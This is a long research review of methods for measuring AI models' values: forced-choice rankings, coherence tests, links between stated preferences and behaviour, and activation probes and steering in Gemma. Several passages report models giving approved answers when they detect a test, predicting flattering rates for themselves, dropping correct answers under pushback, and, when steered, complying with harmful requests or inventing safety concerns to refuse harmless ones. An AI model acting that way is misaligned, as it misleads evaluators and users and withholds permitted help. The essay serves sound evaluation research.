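The Center publishes its exact prompts and the outcome of every pair, and it ranks the entities separately for each wording of the question, so outsiders can check the results. But each wording yields only two answers per pair, one in each order, and "equal" is not an option. The Center also drops refusals, so if a model refuses in one order and answers in the other, the remaining answer apparently counts as a win even though position may have affected it. This makes a ranking hard to judge without the refusal rate. The Center presents the rankings as each model's own preferences, but they more directly show which name the model gives when asked to pick one.

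Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested what happens when models don't have to choose. Their paper, *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), is unrelated to the study of leading spaces with the same title. It compares 24 models' stated and revealed preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, the models compared two values in the abstract. For revealed preferences, they chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas where the values conflicted. In some runs, they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

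When models had these options, they used them for between 48.2% and 100% of the stated comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the values using only the decisive answers:

- With forced choices in both parts, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2.
- When models could stay neutral in the stated part only, the correlations rose markedly, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
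- When models could stay neutral in both parts, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below.

The rise suggests that many of the forced answers to abstract questions were close to arbitrary, and leaving them out revealed a clearer ranking. The fall is harder to interpret, because a model that is neutral on 95% of the 120 possible pairs leaves only six decisive comparisons, too few to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a conflict between the model's stated values and its choices.

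Neutral answers don't prove that a model is indifferent, because developers may have trained it to say "it depends" about moral questions. The safest approach is to run the test both with and without a neutral option, and to report how often the model chose it.

### More of a good thing

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should normally still do so when the preferred outcome improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder. To take an invented example, a ladder might run from a treaty that slightly slows the death of a coral reef to one that fully restores it. The researchers kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by GPT-5.5.

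They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one statement. A curve passes if it never falls from one version to the next.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. So they could tell which version was better, but their choices often didn't follow that order when they compared each version with something else.

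This is less at odds with *Utility Engineering* than it seems, because a curve fails if it dips even once. If each of the six steps went the right way 92% of the time, independently of the others, only 61% of curves would pass. A curve of random win rates with no ties would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing.

Another weakness of the pass rate is that it counts flat curves as passes, so a model can pass by always rejecting the ladder's outcome, however good it becomes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of all. At least 22% of its curves must therefore have passed without a significant trend.

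Ajayi and colleagues find no steady improvement with scale. Without reasoning, the pass rates for the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 were 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning raised them to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% but reduced the share of curves with a significant trend for all three versions, so some of the gain may come from flatter curves. In GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Three sizes of one model are limited evidence against a trend that *Utility Engineering* found across 23 models, especially since developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

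Another way to test coherence is to combine outcomes. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, which ranged from writing a poem to planning attacks on nuclear power plants and included "Do nothing". They then chose between sequences of two tasks. If ratings are additive and a Bradley–Terry fit rates "Do nothing" at 0, a poem at 1.2 and a design for a sea creature at 0.8, the poem followed by the design should be rated about 2.0.

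The ratings for sequences correlated with the sums of the single-task ratings. For Haiku, however, doing nothing ranked below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks, which can't happen if the ratings add up. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a person might also enjoy one task and find two too much. But it means a rating for a single task may not apply to a longer job.

The experiment also compared free-text replies with replies in a fixed format that forced a choice. The same tasks rated above doing nothing in both formats, and the same tasks rated below it, but the size of some ratings changed substantially. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left less data about the lowest-rated tasks.

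### Short answers and long ones

People often ask an assistant for a full discussion rather than a one-letter answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether models express the same values in both formats. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas involving 301 values, and tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

For the short answers, each model chose one of two actions. Choosing to tell a friend about an illness, for example, might count in favour of honesty and courage, and against privacy. Nair and Wang estimated each value's strength with a statistical model, related to the Thurstone model, that adds up the strengths of all the values behind an action.

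For the long answers, the researchers asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the ones that supported its preferred values. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. If honesty first appeared in the second of ten arguments, its position was 0.2. A lower average position across dilemmas counted as a stronger preference.

The short and long answers correlated only weakly, and instruction tuning improved the match only modestly. Some of the mismatch could come from the scoring, since a choice of action and an argument's place in a list are different kinds of evidence. A writer may also put an argument first because it is easy to explain. But Nair and Wang also found weak correlations between long answers of different lengths, all scored in the same way. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched answers with five.

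These models are small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Still, if asking for more arguments can change the ranking, a one-word completion probably doesn't reliably show what a model emphasises in an essay.

### Forced choice or rating scale?

Didenko and colleagues describe several conflicting findings about how forced choice affects models' answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that choices among fixed options looked close to random once they had corrected for the options' order and labels. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects grew stronger when models could answer freely, whereas Moore and colleagues found answers fairly consistent between the fixed and free formats. CDEval, an earlier benchmark, examined six of GPT-4's free-text replies and found that five took no side.

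These findings may all be correct for the models and questions involved. A rating scale is better for testing whether a model approves of something at all, because a forced choice produces a winner even when the model dislikes both options. But a model can give two good things the top rating on a scale, so forced choice is better for testing which one the model prefers.

For their own benchmark, Didenko and colleagues used forced choices between two reasonable actions in 224 invented situations, partly because models may have memorised published surveys. They tested 20 models. The ranking of the models was more stable than chance across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, although average scores shifted considerably. Pooled over all models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.797 when a model judged someone else's behaviour and 0.573 when it acted as an agent.

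However, they always showed the options in the same order. The counted answer was the second option in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it automatically. A model that always picked the second option would score 91.5% on these items. It would also rank near the top for every topic and in every language, so a stable ranking may partly reflect stable habits of choosing by position. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to repeat the test with both orders.

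### The approved answer

With any of these instruments, a model may recognise the test and give the answer people approve of. Didenko and colleagues warn that questionnaires often name the quality they measure, which makes the respectable answer easy to spot. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 describes itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggests someone is judging its answers.

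Cook and colleagues also had open-weight models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Most models split the money nearly equally. Some models' written reasoning referred to economic research, so they may have been repeating what they had learned about such experiments. When the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

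One explanation is that the models were fair only when they recognised a test of fairness. But a currency exchange also gives less reason to think about another person's share, so even a fair person might keep more. A better disguise would change the setting but still include someone who clearly loses out, such as a colleague whose bonus depends on the split.

### Reading a match or a mismatch

To compare a completion probe with these instruments, a researcher should use the same list of answers for all of them. The nine value words in the earlier invented distribution make 36 pairs, or 72 questions if each pair is asked in both orders. The researcher can correlate the rankings from the forced choices and the completions. With only nine words, the correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a longer list is better.

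Noise in either instrument also lowers the correlation. A standard formula gives the expected value:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Here, reliability means how well an instrument's results correlate when the researcher repeats it. If the completions have a reliability of 0.5 and the forced choices 0.8, their results would correlate at only about 0.63 even if the underlying scores matched perfectly.

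Actual agreement can be much lower. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study that gave models both a values questionnaire and situations to complete in free text. The median rank correlation between the two within the same model was 0.04 (n = 14). Noise alone would explain a correlation this low only if at least one of the instruments was very unreliable. The models completed whole situations, not short stems, but this task is still closer to a completion probe than any multiple-choice test is.

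A mismatch between these methods doesn't show which one is wrong. A model might complete the stem about life with "love" because the phrase is common, choose health over love because illness seems more urgent, and rate both as very important. These answers don't contradict each other, but a researcher who reported only the completion couldn't justify claiming that the model values love most.

Agreement between two methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses. A common phrase can make "love" a more likely completion but has less influence on a choice between two labelled options, while position bias affects the choice but not the open completion. If "love" ranks first in both, neither error is a likely explanation on its own. The agreement could still come from training the assistant to give approved answers, or from a strong association between "love" and "important" in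 the training text. It therefore supports the claim that the model tends to favour love in its answers across formats, but we would need a separate test to tell whether that tendency affects what the model does.

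## Checking whether the result predicts what the model does

If a model values love, knowing this should help us predict more than its answers to other questions about love. When economists ask people what they would pay for a cleaner river, one way they check the answers is to see what people pay when the money is real. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies economists' methods to language models, notes that this check has no direct equivalent for a respondent with nothing at stake. The nearest substitute is what a model does in ordinary use, such as the advice it gives, the requests it refuses and the quality of its work.

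### What a fair test needs

The researcher should measure the preference and the behaviour in separate sessions. A model continues whatever text it is given, including its own earlier answers. If it has just written that it prefers a famine charity, it may recommend that charity in its next reply only because this fits the conversation so far.

The test should use one model and vary what the preference is about. If one model rates honesty higher than another does and also lies less, any of the many differences between them could explain why it lies less. Researchers learn more by having one model rank many charities and then giving it the same task repeatedly, changing only the charity's name.

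The researcher should also write down the prediction beforehand, because with several models and behaviours some results will look significant by chance.

Two controls make the results easier to interpret. One is a change that ought to affect the behaviour, such as telling the model to try harder. If the behaviour doesn't change, the task probably couldn't have detected a preference either. The other is a prediction made without any data from the model, for example from the average behaviour of other models.

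The studies in this section measured preferences with forced choices, rankings, questionnaires, self-ratings or graded chat replies. None used a completion probe, so their results don't show how well a model's completion of an open stem would predict its behaviour.

### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) come closest to this design in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, "with the most positive impact is", much like a completion stem. But the prompt listed both options, and the researchers recorded the written answer rather than the probabilities.

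The rankings from these choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly. They had almost no correlation with alphabetical order, which rules out one trivial explanation for such orderly choices. In separate queries, Slama and colleagues then measured several behaviours. Positive numbers in this table mean that the model's behaviour favoured the recipients it ranked higher:

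| Behaviour | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending one of two recipients | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Answering reading questions correctly | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Refusing less often to answer reading questions | no refusals | no refusals | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

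The match with donation advice is what we would expect from a consistent adviser, because the preference question asked which recipient does more good in the world and the advice question asked which one a lottery winner should give to. The match shows that the model's judgement carries over to a practical request in a separate session, which matters to anyone who follows the advice, but it doesn't show that the model wants a particular recipient to get the money.

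The refusals could have a similar explanation. In models C, D and E, appeals to neutrality made up 27% to 30% of refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, but 1% to 2% for the highest-ranked quarter. This suggests to me that the lower-ranked recipients were more controversial. A model trained to avoid controversy might refuse more often for these recipients, whatever its preferences.

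For the reading questions, a user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to one of the recipients if the model answered correctly. Model C's accuracy rose fairly regularly with its preference for the recipient (a correlation of 0.64), but only slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5%. Models A and E showed no significant relationship. Model D's negative correlation missed the threshold set in advance but met it on a second set of questions. Slama and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence.

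Each model also did longer tasks with tools, using web research problems from the GAIA benchmark and security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. It worked on behalf of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients, and its success rate didn't differ significantly between the two groups. However, with 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs per group, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench, so an effect as small as model C's would not be detectable.

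### Promised outcomes and plain exhortation

Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. After fitting utilities to seven models' choices, they had the models write persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in another. The outcomes included saving 1,000 people of a given nationality and saving 60 giant pandas.

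Three judge models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes. Leaving out ties, the results were:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

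The confidence interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so an average effect of more than about four points is unlikely. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce a larger effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models could have done better, since exhortation improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Some of that improvement may be due to length, since exhortation made the incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer texts. Exhortation still works as a control, because a control only has to show that a prompt can change the work in a way the judges notice. The harmful outcomes also show that the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

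Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found in this way don't motivate the models as desires motivate people. The evidence supports that conclusion for these tasks. The preferences could still have effects elsewhere, because a preference can guide choices without changing effort. For example, a conscientious translator may have a favourite charity and still translate equally well for every charity. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

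### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies largely agree on task performance. One found differences of less than a percentage point in a few models and none on longer tasks, and the other found no reliable difference in writing quality. The strong correlations come from donation advice, where the answer itself expresses the model's ranking. In the writing competition, the ranking could affect quality only by making the model work harder.

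I therefore don't think they conflict, but the distinction between advice and effort doesn't fully explain the results, since the recipient of the donation did affect how long models persisted in the *Value Leakage* experiment. Persistence and quality are different measures of effort, and a preference might affect one without the other.

The results in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to contradict the finding on effort. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and carried out the one they chose. When a model chose the same task twice from a pair, it had earlier rated that task 12 points higher, on average, than the other. Ratings also correlated with the judged quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41.

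But here the task varied rather than the outcome. One low-rated task was to count from one to a billion, which no model can finish in a single reply. A low rating may therefore predict poor work without causing it. When Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same, a prefix calling it pointless reliably made the work worse, while promises of money and other encouragement had mixed effects. Zhou and Ackerman found something similar.

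### What models say they would do

A more direct approach is to ask a model how it would behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine behavioural evaluations with nine models, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushes back. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject, and Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for all of them.

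Across the evaluations, these were the average correlations between predicted and measured rates:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
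| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.04 is partly due to the scoring, since a model that predicts the same rate every time scores zero. When the models only had to say which of two situations would produce the behaviour more often, the correlation rose to 0.22. Asking how a model would resolve a conflict between its stated values gave a correlation of 0.09. First-person questions also made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

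Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of stated preferences, including the one by Slama and colleagues, lacked a baseline that ignores the tested model's own answers. A partial correlation shows how much this could matter:

partial r = (r_sb − r_sm · r_bm) / √((1 − r_sm²)(1 − r_bm²))

Here s is the model's stated ranking, b its behaviour and m the average behaviour of other models. Suppose the stated ranking correlates at 0.95 with the model's advice. If other models' average advice correlates at 0.90 with both, the partial correlation is 0.74, so the ranking predicts much of how this model's advice differs from other models' advice. With 0.97 in place of 0.90, the partial correlation falls to 0.15, and the ranking predicts the advice mainly because most models would give the same advice.

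### Questionnaires, dilemmas and written advice

The same problem appears in *Knowing But Not Doing*, by Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026). They gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The models then chose among actions, each representing one of the values, in situations taken from 3,000 Reddit posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with the choices at only 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for 47 people.

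These "actions" are options in a multiple-choice question, so the study compares two kinds of answer, much as Shen and colleagues did with action ratings. With only ten values, a single correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Averaging over ten models adds little certainty, because their choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher. The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average choices of the people. The choices may therefore mostly reflect which advice seems sensible to nearly everyone, which a questionnaire about personal values isn't designed to predict.

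*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares the values a model endorses with those in the advice it writes freely. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o first classified each of the ten values as one a reply should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally, and later wrote the reply. A judge model labelled the values in the reply. The match was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Having GPT-4o reason first lowered the match to 0.42. On a smaller sample, reasoning also lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B but raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

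The size of the gap is hard to interpret because a value the reply never mentions counts as neutral. If a model generates a statement that security matters and then gives safe advice without mentioning security, the score may record a mismatch. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately with people's (kappa of 0.62). This disagreement would lower the measured match even for a perfectly consistent model.

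### Predicting replies from value rankings

In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) inferred models' value rankings from what the models wrote, rather than by asking about their values. They used 43,960 chat questions from an earlier study, each of which sets two values against each other. A grading model scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results of these comparisons to rank the values. On questions left out of the fit, the ranking predicted the winning value 62.4% of the time for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

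They then had an auditing model hold longer conversations with four models, using 20 pairs of values. Grok-4 rated "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint" by 7.10 points, which implies craft would win 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap was only 1.73, which implies craft would win 85% of the time. The conversations mostly matched the predicted order, but less closely for GPT-4.1-mini, whose gaps tended to be smaller. Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated, so a general picture of AI assistants can't explain both.

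This is encouraging, but the rankings themselves come from behaviour, so the result shows that replies to some chat questions help predict replies to others, not that stated preferences do. The rankings also failed to predict refusals. When borderline requests were rewritten to appeal to each model's top-ranked values, the models generally refused just as often. Hua and colleagues describe the work as an interim note, and 20 pairs are too few to show where the rankings stop working.

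### Values in real conversations

The list of values behind those questions came from *Values in the Wild* (Saffron Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which started with 700,000 conversations that users had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in February 2025. Claude models selected the 308,210 in which the reply depended on more than facts, and named the values that each reply stated or demonstrated. If a user complained about a mismatched role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8% of the cases they checked.

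The most common were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of the conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9%. Others depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" of discussions of controversial events. To find such links, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together (O) with how often they would if they were unrelated (E):

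residual = (O − E) / √(E · (1 − p_value) · (1 − p_task))

Here p_value and p_task are the shares of conversations with that value and that task. A link counted as significant if its residual was above 4.33. In a hypothetical sample of 300,000 conversations, 3,000 show a certain value and 6,000 are about relationships, so we would expect 60 to do both if the two were unrelated. If 180 do, the residual is 15.7, a very strong link, but only 3% of the relationship conversations show the value. A strong link therefore doesn't mean that the value is common in conversations on that subject.

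How often a value appears also depends on what users ask for. Suppose a model expresses "healthy boundaries" in 30% of conversations about relationships and in 1% of all others. If relationships make up 5% of its conversations, the value appears in about 2.5% of the total. If they make up 20%, it appears in 6.8%, although the model hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore compare two models within the same kind of task or, better, give both the same requests.

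The labelling method increased users' influence on the results, because it counted helping users with their own values as a sign that Claude held those values. When Claude replied supportively to users who had expressed a value, both the user and Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. When Claude strongly resisted a user, the figure was 1.2%. Those cases, 3.0% of the conversations, are better evidence of what Claude contributes, since it can't have copied the values from the user. But they mostly involve requests that Anthropic's rules forbid, so they are weak evidence of how Claude would weigh love against health.

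Claude was also labelling its own conversations and may tend to find helpfulness in them. A different scorer might have produced a different list, since *STONIC* (2026) found that value labels change with the scorer. The researchers define values by patterns in the replies and make no claim about what underlies those patterns.

### A predictive test for a completion probe

With only small changes, the design used by Slama and colleagues could test a completion probe. A researcher could give a model the stem "The charity that does the most good is" and record the probability of each of 60 charity names as the complete answer. In fresh sessions, users would ask the model which of two charities to support, with each pair presented in both orders. The researcher might predict in advance that the probabilities will correlate positively with the advice in at least four of five models. With 60 charities,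 a correlation of about 0.25 would be statistically significant.

Fame is the main alternative explanation, because a model may both write and recommend well-known names more often. To test this, the researcher should measure each name's probability after a neutral stem such as "One example of a charity is" and use it as m in the partial correlation. If the link between the probe and the advice then disappears, the probe predicted the advice only because it measured how familiar the names are.

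## Looking for the preference inside the model

Even when a completion predicts what a model does, it may reflect only a familiar name or a common phrase. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer and look for something that works like a preference.

### Reading a direction instead of a word

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma 3 27B, each list has 5,376 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

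score = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. For example, if the activations are (2, 0, 1), the weights are (0.5, −1, 0.25) and b = 0, the score is 1.25. The weights define a direction, and activations that lie further along it score higher. A researcher usually fits the weights to examples whose scores are known, then tests them on new examples.

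A completion probe reads the model's output instead. Each token's logit is also a weighted sum of the model's final activations, but the weights come from the model's own training. The sum for "love" shows only how strongly the model is inclined to write "love" next. With a linear probe, the researcher decides what the score should track and can read it at any layer, even when the model isn't about to write a value word. But the fitted probe will use anything in the activations that correlates with the known scores, whether or not the model uses it.

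### A moral direction in BERT

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early search for values inside a model, using a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences. The researchers put verbs such as "lie", "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", and the model turned each question into a list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these lists, treated as points, varied most, and called it the moral direction.

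Scores along this direction correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The direction also distinguished "killing time" (0.4) from "killing people" (−1.0). But it accounted for only 25.64% of the variation between the questions, and the researchers had picked verbs that were clearly good, neutral or bad. With random verbs, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best and sometimes absent.

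They also ran a completion probe, "[action] is a [MASK] behaviour", on the same actions. They left out the word "common" as too general, although it was BERT's top completion for most neutral and positive actions. For "harming strangers", the top words were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural", while the score on the moral direction was −1.0, close to people's views. For "helping old people", the top word was "dangerous", and the moral direction score was only 0.1, although people gave 0.8 and 0.9. The moral direction matched people's judgements better than the probe in some cases, but it measures which actions people approve of, not what BERT would choose.

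### From happy and sad to Europe and Africa

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, wanted to find preferences that models decline to state. They asked thirteen models, now outdated, which of two words was "more positive", and fitted a linear probe to the activations for the two words:

log-odds of preferring a to b = w · (h_a − h_b)

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which each word's strength is w · h. The correct answers were the model's own replies for seven of the models and human labels for the other six. The training pairs were harmless: good and bad actions, pleasant and unpleasant emotions, larger and smaller numbers. Middle layers worked best. A probe trained on one kind of pair was 93% accurate on the others.

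Tang and colleagues then applied the probes to countries, religions and political ideologies. For Mistral 7B, which refused to compare countries, European countries ranked above African ones in 65.6% of pairs. Their listed results favour Europe in ten of the thirteen models, although they state the opposite in one sentence of their text.

They describe these results as implicit preferences. A simpler reading is that the probe learned to detect pleasant associations, and English text mentions some countries alongside war or famine more often than others. Their comparison of two versions of GPT-J fits this reading. Left-wing ideologies won 71.3% of pairs in the original model and 44.7% in a version trained further on posts from a far-right forum. Further training can therefore change the associations, but the probe doesn't show whether either model would act on them.

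### The tasks that Gemma prefers

More recent work starts from choices between things a model can actually do. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. An earlier report on the Gemma experiments, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes the procedure in detail.

In each comparison, the instruction-tuned Gemma received two tasks, chose one and carried it out. The 10,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each task appeared in about 15 comparisons, and a Thurstone model fitted to the choices gave each task a utility. Mathematics and fiction ranked high and harmful requests low. Utilities from three repetitions with different random seeds correlated at 0.94 with the first set.

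To train the probe, the researchers showed Gemma one task at a time, with no choice to make, and recorded the activations at the point where its reply would begin. They fitted the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ_t (u_t − w · h_t − b)² + α · Σ_k w_k²

where u_t is the utility of task t. The second sum penalises large weights, because a probe with more than 5,000 of them could otherwise fit the noise in the utilities. They then tested the probe on new tasks:

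| Source of the numbers given to the probe | Correlation with Gemma's utilities |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Gemma | 0.86 |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma, on topics left out of training | 0.82 |
| Base version of Gemma | 0.63 |
| Small text-embedding model, on topics left out of training | 0.35 |

A text-embedding model turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning. It has no access to Gemma's activations, so this baseline estimates how well one could predict the ranking from the task text alone. For example, a probe could do well by recognising mathematics problems, which Gemma often chooses.

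The figure of 0.35 came from an embedding model with only 22 million parameters, so it made Gemma's activations look more special than they are. When a reader objected, the report's author tried a stronger embedding model, which scored close to the base version of Gemma. Gilg and colleagues use the stronger baseline in their paper. The instruction-tuned Gemma still beats it, and by more on topics left out of training. Its activations therefore seem to contain information about its choices that a good description of the task doesn't supply, but the base model's 0.63 may come mostly from representing the task well.

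The 0.63 result also doesn't show that the base model has these preferences, because the probe was predicting the instruction-tuned model's choices. Christian and colleagues, by contrast, found value differences in the base models' own log-probabilities.

### Same task, different preference

If a probe reads only the content of a task, its score should not change when the model's preference changes but the task stays the same. The researchers tested this by adding sentences such as "You hate cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the subject mentioned, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task. The correlation was 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese.

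In a stricter version, Gemma received a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence expressed a like or dislike of something. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the score for the task matching that sentence changed the most out of 50 tasks.

This is good evidence that the probe recognises more than topics. But it could still be responding to a match between the task and something praised in the added sentence. Gilg and colleagues accept that they didn't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

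Training a preference into the model's weights avoids the problem, because the prompt can stay identical, but the results are mixed. On eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to have different characters, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted each version's utilities better than the ordinary model's utilities did. But when the researchers trained Qwen 3.5 122B to be sadistic, the original probe's scores had a correlation of −0.10 with the new utilities. A new probe trained on the sadistic version reached 0.71, so that version's activations did contain information about its choices, but mostly not along the original probe's direction.

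### Pushing the activations along the direction

To find out whether a direction affects choices, researchers can add it to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering:

h′ = h + c · m · w

Here w has length one, m is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the size of the push. Gilg and colleagues pushed the activations for one task up the direction and those for the other task down it. Across 150 pairs of tasks, Gemma's probability of choosing a task was 94 percentage points higher when they pushed that task's activations up than when they pushed them down. The pushes were only about 5% of the activations' length.

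The earlier report found a shift of only about 17% on pairs where Gemma had no firm choice. A random direction had almost no effect. The choice of layer probably explains much of the improvement. The first probe came from layer 31, where the utilities were easiest to read, but steering worked best at layer 23 and hardly at all beyond layer 35.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because 38 of the 150 pairs shared at least one task with the set used to choose the layer. Steering also changed more than the choice between two tasks. Steering along the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering against it made Gemma invent safety concerns to refuse harmless requests. The direction may therefore represent something like willingness to do what the user asks, which overlaps with preferring a task but isn't the same.

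In a pilot on Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe predicted utilities even better (0.946) than on Gemma, but steering had little effect. Pushes of about 5% of the activations' length moved the choices by at most 6 percentage points, and those up to 40 times as large moved them by at most 17 points. These estimates are rough because the pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but they show why an accurate probe isn't evidence that the model uses the direction.

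Removing the preference direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. Removing a random direction changed more of them, which is odd if the preference direction is important. Gilg and colleagues suggest that many other directions also contribute to the choice. They claim only that pushing along the preference direction can change choices, and do not claim that Gemma's choices depend on it.

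### What the probe may be reading instead

The most common worry is that a probe picks up topic or tone rather than preference. Suppose that 70% of the variation in utilities lies between topics. A probe that gave every task its topic's average utility would then correlate with the utilities at √0.7, or about 0.84, without predicting any preference within a topic. Gilg and colleagues found something like this in Gemma. After they removed their probe's direction and fitted a new probe to what was left, the new probe predicted new tasks on familiar topics almost as well but failed on unfamiliar ones.

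Testing on unfamiliar topics is therefore essential, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because topics overlap. For example, a probe trained on harmful requests can detect harm in a question about computer security. Harmful requests don't seem to be driving the result in Gemma, though. When the researchers removed the main collection of them and retrained the probe, the new direction was nearly the same as the old one (a cosine of 0.96, where 1 means identical).

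The labels are a more basic problem for using internal evidence to settle an argument about prompts. The probe learned from answers to a forced-choice prompt, so if that prompt measures something other than preference, an accurate probe will measure the same thing. For example, if Gemma tends to pick whichever task is easier to begin, both the utilities and the probe will reflect ease.

Position bias is less of a risk here because the probe reads one task at a time, so there is no position to detect. But position does affect the model's choice. Gilg and colleagues copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into another with the tasks in the opposite order, which reversed about 84% of choices. Copying them into a prompt with two unrelated tasks still reversed about 31%, so part of what they copied amounted to "choose the first one" or "choose the second one".

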